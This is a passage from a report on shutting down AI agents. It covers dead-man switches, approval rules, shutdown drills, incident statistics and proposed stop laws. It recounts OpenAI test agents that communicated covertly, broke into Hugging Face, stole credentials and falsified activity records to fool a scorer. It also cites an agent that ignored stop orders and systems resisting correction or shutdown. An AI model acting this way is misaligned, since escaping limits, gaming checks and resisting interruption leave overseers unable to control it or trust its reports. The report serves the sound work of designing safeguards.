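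So AC-3(2) neither requires nor forbids two approvals for an emergency stop. A company's faulty patches may not threaten public safety, but the concern about delay also applies to them. The control cross-references backups and the erasure of storage media, where two-person control makes sense because nobody can restore destroyed data and a short wait usually does no harm.

### Heartbeats from two controllers

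A dead-man switch can depend on two controllers, such as an orchestrator and a backup, with each controller's silence counting as a vote to stop the agents. If the agents need both heartbeats to continue, they stop when either controller falls silent, which is the 1oo2 rule. If they need only one, they stop only when both controllers fall silent, which is 2oo2. The word "both" is easy to misread because requiring both heartbeats to continue makes a stop easier, while requiring both approvals to stop makes it harder.

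Kenexis describes the same arrangement in electrical circuits. Many industrial plants shut down when current stops flowing. If two switches are wired in series, opening either one stops the current, but if they are wired in parallel, both must open.

Suppose each controller fails once every 30 days and takes an hour to repair. If the agents need heartbeats from both controllers to keep running, they will stop about every 15 days. If they need only one heartbeat and the failures are independent, they will stop about once in 30 years. A software update that crashes both controllers would make stops much more frequent in the one-heartbeat setup.

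Accepting either heartbeat is dangerous when the operator stops a controller on purpose. In the coding example, the operator kills the faulty orchestrator at 2 p.m., but the backup keeps sending heartbeats, so the sub-agents keep their access. If the backup has copied the task list, it may continue distributing the faulty patches. The operator has to stop the backup as well.

An independent monitor is usually a better source for the second heartbeat. If services require fresh heartbeats from both the orchestrator and the monitor, the monitor can stop the agents by withholding its own, even when a stop command could not get through the network. But the agents also stop whenever the monitor fails.

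A network partition creates another problem if an agent needs a heartbeat from only one controller to keep running. Two controllers may each keep control of half the agents and give the two halves conflicting instructions. With three controllers and a rule that agents need heartbeats from two, agents can continue on only one side of the partition. This is two-of-three voting, because an agent stops when it no longer receives heartbeats from two of the three controllers.

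The same logic would apply to proposals Perez describes for AI chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. If renewal required both, either could stop the chips by declining, but if either could renew alone, both would have to decline.

### One to stop, two to restart

An operator can require one approval to stop agents and two to restart them. A false stop usually means some lost work, whereas restarting faulty agents can repeat the original harm, and a restart can usually wait a few minutes for a second opinion. Safety practice in other fields supports letting one person order a stop. Perez notes that under the machinery standard ISO 13850, a single human action starts an emergency stop, and that California lets the operator in charge of a refinery unit order a shutdown alone.

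*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists restarting a safety-critical industrial process among the actions that may need human approval. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a stricter design in which an agent's persistent halt ends only when an identified person signs a decision to end it, and a cryptographic record shows who took control and on what evidence. The paper reports that the design behaved as predicted in 3,812 halts and in 7,000 tests of rules requiring several approvers. Such tests can show that software enforces a two-person restart rule, but not that two people decide better than one when to restart.

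The two-person rule must also cover the platform's automatic restarts. Disabling the switch should require two approvals too, because a disabled switch can't stop an agent in a later emergency. The same goes for any change with a similar effect, such as raising the heartbeat timeout from 30 seconds to 30 days, exempting an agent or deleting the monitor's credentials. If engineers need to disable the switch for maintenance, the permission can lapse after two hours, and any one of them should be able to turn the switch back on sooner.

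The main drawback is that one malicious or careless person can stop the agents repeatedly, and the operator has to find two people to restart them each time. As with a monitor, the operator can limit how many agents one person may stop, and can let two other people suspend that person's authority.

When interrupting an agent would cause large losses, one party could be allowed to pause it, while terminating it or deleting its saved work could require two. The pause has to be reliable, though. Khan found that when a paused agent resumes, some agent frameworks repeat an action completed before the pause, so a payment made just before the pause might go out twice.

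### What the two approvers still share

Requiring two approvals doesn't protect against a fault in something both approvers depend on. If they sign in through the same login service, an outage locks out both, and an intruder who controls the service may be able to approve as either of them. NIST describes "accounts of last resort", which are local accounts that remain available when the network is down. An operator could give one of these accounts the power to stop agents but not to restart them.

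Both requests may also go through the same chat service. Kodathala and colleagues looked for a limit on how many approval requests an agent can make during a run, and found none on the seven agent platforms where they could measure this. A faulty agent might therefore bury a stop order under hundreds of its own requests. Stop orders need a separate channel, and a phone call may be enough.

The signing key can be an easily missed weakness in a two-approval system. If a server collects both approvals and then signs the shutdown order with a single key, anyone who copies that key can sign an order without either approver. With a threshold signature, each approver holds a share of the key, and the system accepts only a signature made with enough shares. The operator can create three shares and require two, so losing one doesn't prevent a stop.

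Clocks matter because approvals normally expire to prevent reuse. If an approval lasts five minutes and the clock on the server that carries out the shutdown is six minutes fast, the server will reject every approval as expired. Even with accurate clocks, the first approval may expire before the second arrives, which is quite likely if approvers take four minutes on average.

Finally, one program usually carries out the order, no matter how many people approved it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that seven of 300 paired approvals remained unfinished, and that four public workflows built with the automation tool n8n carried out protected actions after a person had rejected them. Kodathala and colleagues also found that on four of eight platforms, stored history or other code could change what ran after approval.

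These tests concerned approvals of agents' actions, but a shutdown program could fail in the same way. If it failed to carry out seven in 300 stop orders, the share of missed stops in this section's first table would rise from 0.25 to about 2.6 per cent when either party may order a stop, and from 9.75 to about 11.9 per cent when both must agree. Adding approvers would not reduce that part of the risk. The operator can find such failures by checking the repository's log for new commits after each drill.

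## What do incidents and shutdown tests show?

Incident records show that people seldom stop a harmful AI system while it is still doing harm, even when they have the means. The records contain less evidence about software agents because few reported incidents involve them. The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's staff had an early chance to stop the agents and decided they didn't need to.

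### Two models code 1,400 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then applied the rules to the other 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident without access to each other's answers. They first coded whether AI was central to the harm, then what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop had been available. If a stop was possible but didn't exist, they also recorded whether it lacked the technology or the legal or institutional authority to use it. Perez examined the disagreements in 200 incidents, then fixed the rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole set.

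After Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm is over doesn't count as stopping it. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. This counts as no stop, although the mall took its robots out of use within days.

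Automatic cut-offs inside the system made up 32 of the 241 stops, the fewest of any kind. Another 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts, and 34 from platforms or cloud providers.

The two models agreed in 91 per cent of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80 per cent on what stopped the system, and in 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two coders who nearly always answer "no stop" will usually agree. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

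*κ* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three values were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. For what stopped the system, the implied chance agreement was about 63 per cent, and the models achieved a little under half of the possible improvement on that. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but the judgements about feasibility are still not very reliable.

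Agreement between the models doesn't guarantee correct coding either. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed the coding of five.

The 80 per cent figure does not measure the chance that an attempted stop will fail, because a catalogue of harms leaves out most of the stops that came early enough to prevent harm and includes only publicly reported incidents.

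### Missing technology, missing authority and unused stops

None of the 1,213 incidents was coded as impossible to stop even in principle. In 632 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was possible but absent. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop, and 126 lacked the technology.

Authority was missing in 83 per cent of the cases involving informational harm, such as fabricated images and false statements, but in only 20 per cent of those involving physical harm. How often it was missing also depends on how independently the system acted. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little human supervision, a definition that includes self-driving cars.

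| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez doesn't report unused stops by kind of system. That column was calculated by subtraction from the other figures, and its total of 340 matches the study's.

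In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system had no stop, the missing element was technology. But the table shows 47 agentic incidents in which a stop was available and nobody used it, so people's failure to act was a more common problem than missing technology. This comparison rests on the least reliable judgements in the study, since agreement between the models was low on both feasibility and autonomy.

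There is even less evidence for agents like the 50 coding agents. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and six software agents.

The finding about missing authority also needs caution because it depends on how Perez classified the cases. Under Perez's rules, fabricated content on platforms counted as a legal gap because the main things missing were a duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. But Perez also noted in the rules that reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible, and giving that more weight would move many cases into the technology column. Perez didn't plan the breakdown by harm and autonomy in advance, and has no figure for how well the two models agreed on it.

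### Stopping the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability inside OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although they should have had no contact. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates when people noticed something and intervened.

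| Date | What people noticed | What they stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | Nothing | The test |
| 5 July | An internal server had failed under the agents' activity | That server and the agents' credentials | The tests, from 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring detected an intruder | The intruder's access to Hugging Face | OpenAI's tests |
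| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | The active test runs | Other work using the same models |
| 20–25 July | The two companies' evidence matched | New launches of the test, then the model family | One leftover version, until 29 July |

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly connected the alert to the test. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Around 26 May, an internal team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the messages' significance in early July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

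The tests stopped on 5 July. Staff took the failed server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet just after midnight UTC.

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff removed the intruder from the affected systems, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, but they did not know whose agents these were and had no control over the agents themselves.

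The attack slowed down partly because of Hugging Face's defence and partly because many agents stopped running. METR found that these agents' runs ended simultaneously around the start of 12 July, but it doesn't know why. They included all the coordinators METR identified, yet other agents continued the attack and copied private source code early the next day.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused to process the intruder's commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A company that plans to build a monitor on a commercial model should check that the model will process records of an attack.

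Finding the agents' owner took longer than shutting the agents out. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. This was nine days after the first breach and seven days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

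OpenAI's investigation began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July with a separate alert about activity in its own systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Ending the runs didn't remove everything the agents had left behind, so early on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the model family by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

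These times come from OpenAI. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but the agreed scope left out the company's safeguards and its response. OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

### Would the safeguards have acted?

Nobody has rerun the incident with different safeguards, so the answers here are inferences from the published timeline.

Nobody was supervising what the agents did, but they had a controller, so a dead-man switch probably wouldn't have triggered. The programs running the test were presumably still working, and any heartbeats from them would have kept arriving.

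A dead-man switch could have made the later shutdown more complete, though. If every copy of the model had needed its lease renewed every few minutes to keep running, staff could have shut down the whole family by ending renewals. The version they found on 29 July would have stopped even if nobody had known about it. The leases wouldn't have removed the administrator accounts or cancelled the credentials that agents had taken from other companies.

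OpenAI is also working on a dead-man switch that would end a test if the staff who receive an urgent alert don't respond within a short time. This wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when the staff did respond.

An independent monitor with the authority to pause the agents is the safeguard most likely to have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's data, but people had to decide whether to act on it. However, agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe networks, so a monitor that automatically paused a run at every such alert might have made the test impossible to finish.

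OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate after studying the incident and gave no false-alarm rate. Monitoring several sources would be safer than relying on one. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' activity records, apparently made to fool the program scoring the test, but little sign that the agents tried to alter their written reasoning.

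Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12:33 on 19 July unless they had identified a false alarm. That was about five hours before the actual stop and two hours before the agents read the secrets. It is less clear whether the rule would have helped on 27 June, because staff knew the activity was real but considered it harmless, and they might have counted that as a false alarm.

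Requiring two people to approve a stop would have made no difference on 27 June, because nobody wanted to stop the run. On 19 July it could only have added delay. Letting either of two teams order a stop looks more useful, since the team that noticed the messages in May might then have acted alone.

A second approval might have helped most on 7 July, when the tests resumed two days after staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a server. A second approver who knew about the agents' messages might have objected to the restart, but one with the same incomplete information as the first would probably have agreed.

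### An inbox that emptied itself

A much smaller case involved OpenClaw, an open-source harness that many people run on their own computers. In posts on X in February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent began deleting her e-mail. She had told it to suggest messages for deletion and wait for her approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compressed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait.

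By her account, she sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended it there. A dead-man switch wouldn't have triggered, because she was still in contact with the agent. She had no way from her phone to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

Nothing in her account suggests the agent was trying to avoid being stopped. Among the 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two in which a system resisted interruption. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the Grok chatbot kept inserting the same political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Some models have interfered with shutdown in laboratory studies, so a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

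### Stand-down drills

Operators can look for these problems before an emergency by running stand-down drills. Homeland Security News Wire argues that an organisation should give agents no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey an order to stop. It cites the Hugging Face attack in warning that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together.

For the 50 coding agents, the operator could begin by killing the orchestrator without warning. Other drills could block the link to one machine, have the monitor stop a named agent, or switch off the monitor itself. The agents should be in the middle of harmless work, with a build in the queue and a job scheduled for later, so the drill also tests whether the shutdown reaches pending work. The operator should also start an extra agent that isn't on the orchestrator's list. If the shutdown misses it, the operator has found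 the same kind of gap that left one version of OpenAI's model running.

Some drills should take place at weekends. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and so did the start of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

The most useful measurement in a shutdown test is the time from the trigger to the last action that any service accepted. Suppose the operator kills the orchestrator at 10:00:00. The repository accepts its last commit at 10:00:38, within the 41-second limit for heartbeat-bound credentials, but another service accepts an upload at 10:07. The agents took seven minutes to stop, which an average across the services would hide. The operator should also count the actions accepted after the trigger and any agents or jobs that came back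 later. In tests and real shutdowns alike, the operator should record separately when the decision to stop was made. On 19 July, most of the five and a half hours may have been spent on investigation, which faster shutdown software wouldn't have shortened.

Someone from outside the team that runs the agents should judge whether the drill succeeded. They can check the services' own logs, because an agent's statement that it has stopped is weak evidence, and the false entries METR found are a reason not to rely on the agents' activity records.

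### How often to test

A switch that nobody uses can be broken for months before anyone notices. A software update may have changed a setting, or the credential that lets the monitor stop agents may have expired. If such hidden faults arise at a rate of *λ* a year and drills are *T* years apart, the switch is unavailable about *λT*/2 of the time by PTQ's formula, because a fault arises on average halfway between two drills. At an illustrative rate of one fault every ten years (*λ* = 0.1), the switch is unavailable about 5 per cent of the time with yearly drills and about 0.4 per cent with monthly drills. Agent software changes often, so faults may be more frequent. If they arose once a year, the switch would be unavailable about 4 per cent of the time even with monthly drills.

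The formula assumes that a drill reveals every fault. Suppose one fault in five affects something the drill doesn't cover, such as cancelling scheduled jobs, and is found only by a more thorough test run every five years.

| Time between drills | Unavailable if drills reveal every fault | Unavailable if they miss one fault in five |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 5% | 9% |
| Three months | 1.3% | 6% |
| A month | 0.4% | 5.3% |
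| A week | 0.1% | 5.1% |

A monthly drill that misses a fifth of the faults is slightly worse than a yearly drill that misses none. An operator who already runs monthly drills gains far more by making them thorough than by making them weekly.

Drills can introduce faults too. If engineers forget to reconnect the switch after one drill in 200 and don't notice until the next drill, the switch is unavailable for an extra half a per cent of the time, however often they test. Checking the connection immediately after each drill would prevent most of this downtime.

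A run of successful drills is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A switch that fails on one attempt in five would still pass 12 monthly drills in a row about 7 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that a switch fails on fewer than one attempt in 20, an operator needs 59 successes in a row, which would take almost five years of monthly drills. Daily automatic drills on one or two agents would reach 59 in two months, but they wouldn't show whether the switch can stop all 50 agents at once.

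## Who may order a stop, and what do laws and standards require?

Several parties can each stop part of a deployed agent, but the law rarely specifies which of them must act. Neither the European Union's rule on stop buttons nor the main kill-switch bill in the US Congress mentions agents that have lost contact with their controller. When the US government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, and the company then withdrew both models from everyone.

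### Six parties and what each can reach

Suppose the company with the 50 coding agents rents its machines from a cloud host and its model from an AI developer, and a faulty patch has begun to damage a customer's systems.

| Party | What it can stop | What it usually can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| User who started the task | The session, if the software obeys | Sub-agents and work already handed to other services |
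| Deploying organisation | Its agents' processes, credentials and network access | The model itself and other companies' systems |
| Model provider | The model's replies, for one account or for everyone | Scripts and builds already running, and copies of the model that others host |
| Cloud host | The machines and their network connections | Work on anyone else's machines |
| Affected customer | The agents' access to its own systems | The agents |
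| Government | Whatever it can lawfully order the others to stop | Companies and copies outside its jurisdiction |

The deploying organisation has the broadest access. The model provider can halt all 50 agents at once by suspending the company's account, but this also stops the company's other uses of the model. The cloud host can switch off machines without anyone's cooperation, but it normally doesn't look inside them, so it may not know which ones run the faulty agents.

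Although the affected customer has the best evidence of harm, it has the least control over the source. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face shut out the intruding agents without knowing whose they were.

### When agents cross organisations

Responsibility becomes less clear when one company's agent gives work to another's. Suppose a coding company's agent asks a testing company's agent to run a build, and the testing agent rents machines from a third company. The coding company can withdraw its request, but only the testing company can cancel the build, and the coding company has no contract with the third company.

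Two technical standards help agents work together in this way: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets them exchange messages. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person, so that the affected customer would at least know whom to contact, and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents.

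Courts have begun to settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. In a 2024 case that the paper cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But a ruling on liability doesn't provide a way to stop an agent while it is doing harm.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. A win for the state would give developers a stronger reason to build reliable stops, but it wouldn't by itself establish who has to use them.

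### Perez's four dimensions and forty instruments

Perez breaks the problem into four dimensions. "Technical affordances" are what people can stop, where, how quickly and with what side effects. "Interruption authority" is who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies a stop, and "epistemic standing" is whose knowledge counts when people initiate, confirm or contest a stop.

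The coding company could fail on any of these. Its gateway might be able to cut off the agents in seconds, but the engineer on duty may not have permission to use it. Managers may never have agreed how many flawed patches justify a stop. A customer who calls to report damage may reach a help desk that has no way to pass the report on.

Perez examined forty public and private AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding stopping requirements. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. A Korean law, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only at an agency's request.

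No AI-specific instrument in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognises the risks of agents but does not specify who may order a stop. Perez also found that no leading AI developer's safety framework provides for halting a running model. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for organisations to have ways to deactivate a system and to assign responsibility for doing so, but it is voluntary.

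The survey covers only rules written for AI, so it understates what governments can do under general law. Courts and agencies ended 99 of the incidents in Perez's own study, often after the harm had become public.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the best-known stopping rule, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it.

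The rule was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Article 14(4)(e) doesn't address lost contact. A system with a working stop button but no dead-man switch could comply, while one that stopped itself after 30 seconds without contact might not, if nobody could interrupt it sooner. The article also doesn't require the person who can stop the system to be independent of the operator. The deploying organisation chooses who oversees the system, and they may belong to the team that runs it.

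The article also does not specify how many people must approve a stop. The Act does require two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. That rule does not apply to stopping the system, where requiring a second approval would make a missed stop more likely.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. Perez criticises the Act for leaving open who may order a suspension, what evidence is needed and when the system may return to service.

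### An order about foreign nationals

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows what can happen when an authority orders a stop that nobody can carry out precisely. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It released the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

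On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could cut off accounts but couldn't sort its users by nationality, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the many foreign nationals who live in the United States. So it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

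The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding and published neither the order nor its legal basis. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

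Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged return, which depended on evidence that the company had fixed the problem.

On Perez's dimensions, Anthropic had the technical means to withdraw the models, but the two sides disagreed about who should decide, on what evidence, and whose judgement of the model's safety should count. The means were also not precise enough for the order. A company can apply an order to one group of users precisely only if it already records who belongs to that group. For nationality, that would mean checking the identity documents of a very large number of people, which would reduce their privacy.

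The same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest, at the government's request and under voluntary agreements. Within a few weeks, the government had therefore held back two companies' models without using any law written for that purpose.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reports that Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in and the export law that the government "awkwardly" invoked.

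The *AI Kill Switch Act* would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The company with the 50 coding agents wouldn't be covered because it uses them only for its own work, but its model provider might be.

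Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The government would have to issue these requirements within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but could take 180 days to issue its voluntary standards for shutting a model down. Companies might therefore have to build the shutdown mechanism three months before they saw the standards.

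The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- an AI system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
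- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second kind requires harm to have happened already, but an incident must have occurred in either case, so a prediction of danger isn't enough. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

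The bill might not have covered either event Lieu cited. Its four kinds of incident count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. Since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped, but officials would have to settle that question during the emergency. The text Lieu posted has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, which may explain the gap. The method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards also doesn't easily fit any of the four kinds, because a person who tricks a model into helping hasn't necessarily caused it to hide anything, resist shutdown or pursue a goal of its own.

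A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records. It would also have to notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied with the order. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a mistaken one could last a week before the company got a first answer. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the model.

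Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. Each day's cost would equal about two weeks' revenue from the technology for a company that earns $500 million a year from it, but about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The largest companies could therefore afford to resist for some time.

The bill has no provision for an agent that loses its controller. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is outside the company, the authority to order a stop but not the means to carry one out. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the department would have no direct access to developers' servers. If a fault had disabled the company's own controls, the order would have no effect. The Secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National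 Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order.

### Other proposals

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more directly with ordinary companies' agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, explains that NIST would write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and runs it, monitoring it and revoking its access "at any time". Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. An inventory of agents would help with orphaned ones, since an operator can't revoke the access of an agent it doesn't know about.

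The bill's supporters include companies with products in this field. Infoblox, which sells services for managing internet domain names, praised the bill for promoting standards that build on the domain name system to find agents.

Accounts differ on whether and when the bill was introduced. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave 3 September as the expected date, while Gottheimer's office gives 9 September and ITPro gives 15 September. On 16 September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

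ITPro also reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. Kean's stated aim, for humans to "remain in control of complex artificial intelligence systems", doesn't specify who would order a stop.

The Frontier Act, from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to WLRN, a new official would also license independent organisations to assess how AI companies respond to the risks they detect. These assessors would be closer to an independent monitor than anything in the Kill Switch Act, but their reported role is to assess companies, not stop agents.

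In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that sets up a panel to draft an AI safety guide. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI systems. The order does not require any company to build one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

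| Rule | Status | Covers lost contact? | Requires an independent stopper? | How many must approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | In law, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest | No provision | No | No provision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | No provision | Government may order a stop, but the company carries it out | One Secretary, after consulting two officials |
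| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced September 2026 | Not in the sponsor's summary | Not in the sponsor's summary | Not in the sponsor's summary |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kean) | Introduced 24 September 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| California's order | Signed 18 September 2026 | No requirement reported | No requirement reported | No requirement reported |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework, leaving AI subject to state laws and general statutes. By 20 September, The Indian Express was describing the Kill Switch Act as stalled. Perez wrote on 4 October that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI.

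### Should a government hold the power?

Supporters of a central power argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on a company's willingness to stop its own product. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. A company that stops a model loses revenue, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on people who aren't its customers. Lieu also argues that the government needs a clear process. This is hard to dispute after the Fable 5 order, because the government acted without one, under a law meant for exports.

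Opponents worry that a single order could disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies that use the same model. The Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring the officials who write its rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, along with milder measures such as slowing the model or moving a service to an earlier version. An emergency order, however, would only have to be "proportionate".

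A government could also order a stop to punish a company or help its competitor. The Fable 5 order doesn't show that this happened, but outsiders can't easily rule out a bad motive when the government publishes neither its evidence nor its legal basis. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline. Faster access to a judge would protect companies better, and it wouldn't delay the stop if the order stayed in force during the hearing.

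Computer Weekly quotes a critic named Marlin, who warns that criminals could steal the switch, hold it for ransom or fake an order. Short deadlines increase the risk from fake orders, because a company with 90 minutes to act and a possible fine of $20 million a day has good reason to obey before checking. The Kill Switch Act contains no procedure for proving that an order is genuine. Checking a digital signature and calling a number agreed in advance would take only minutes.

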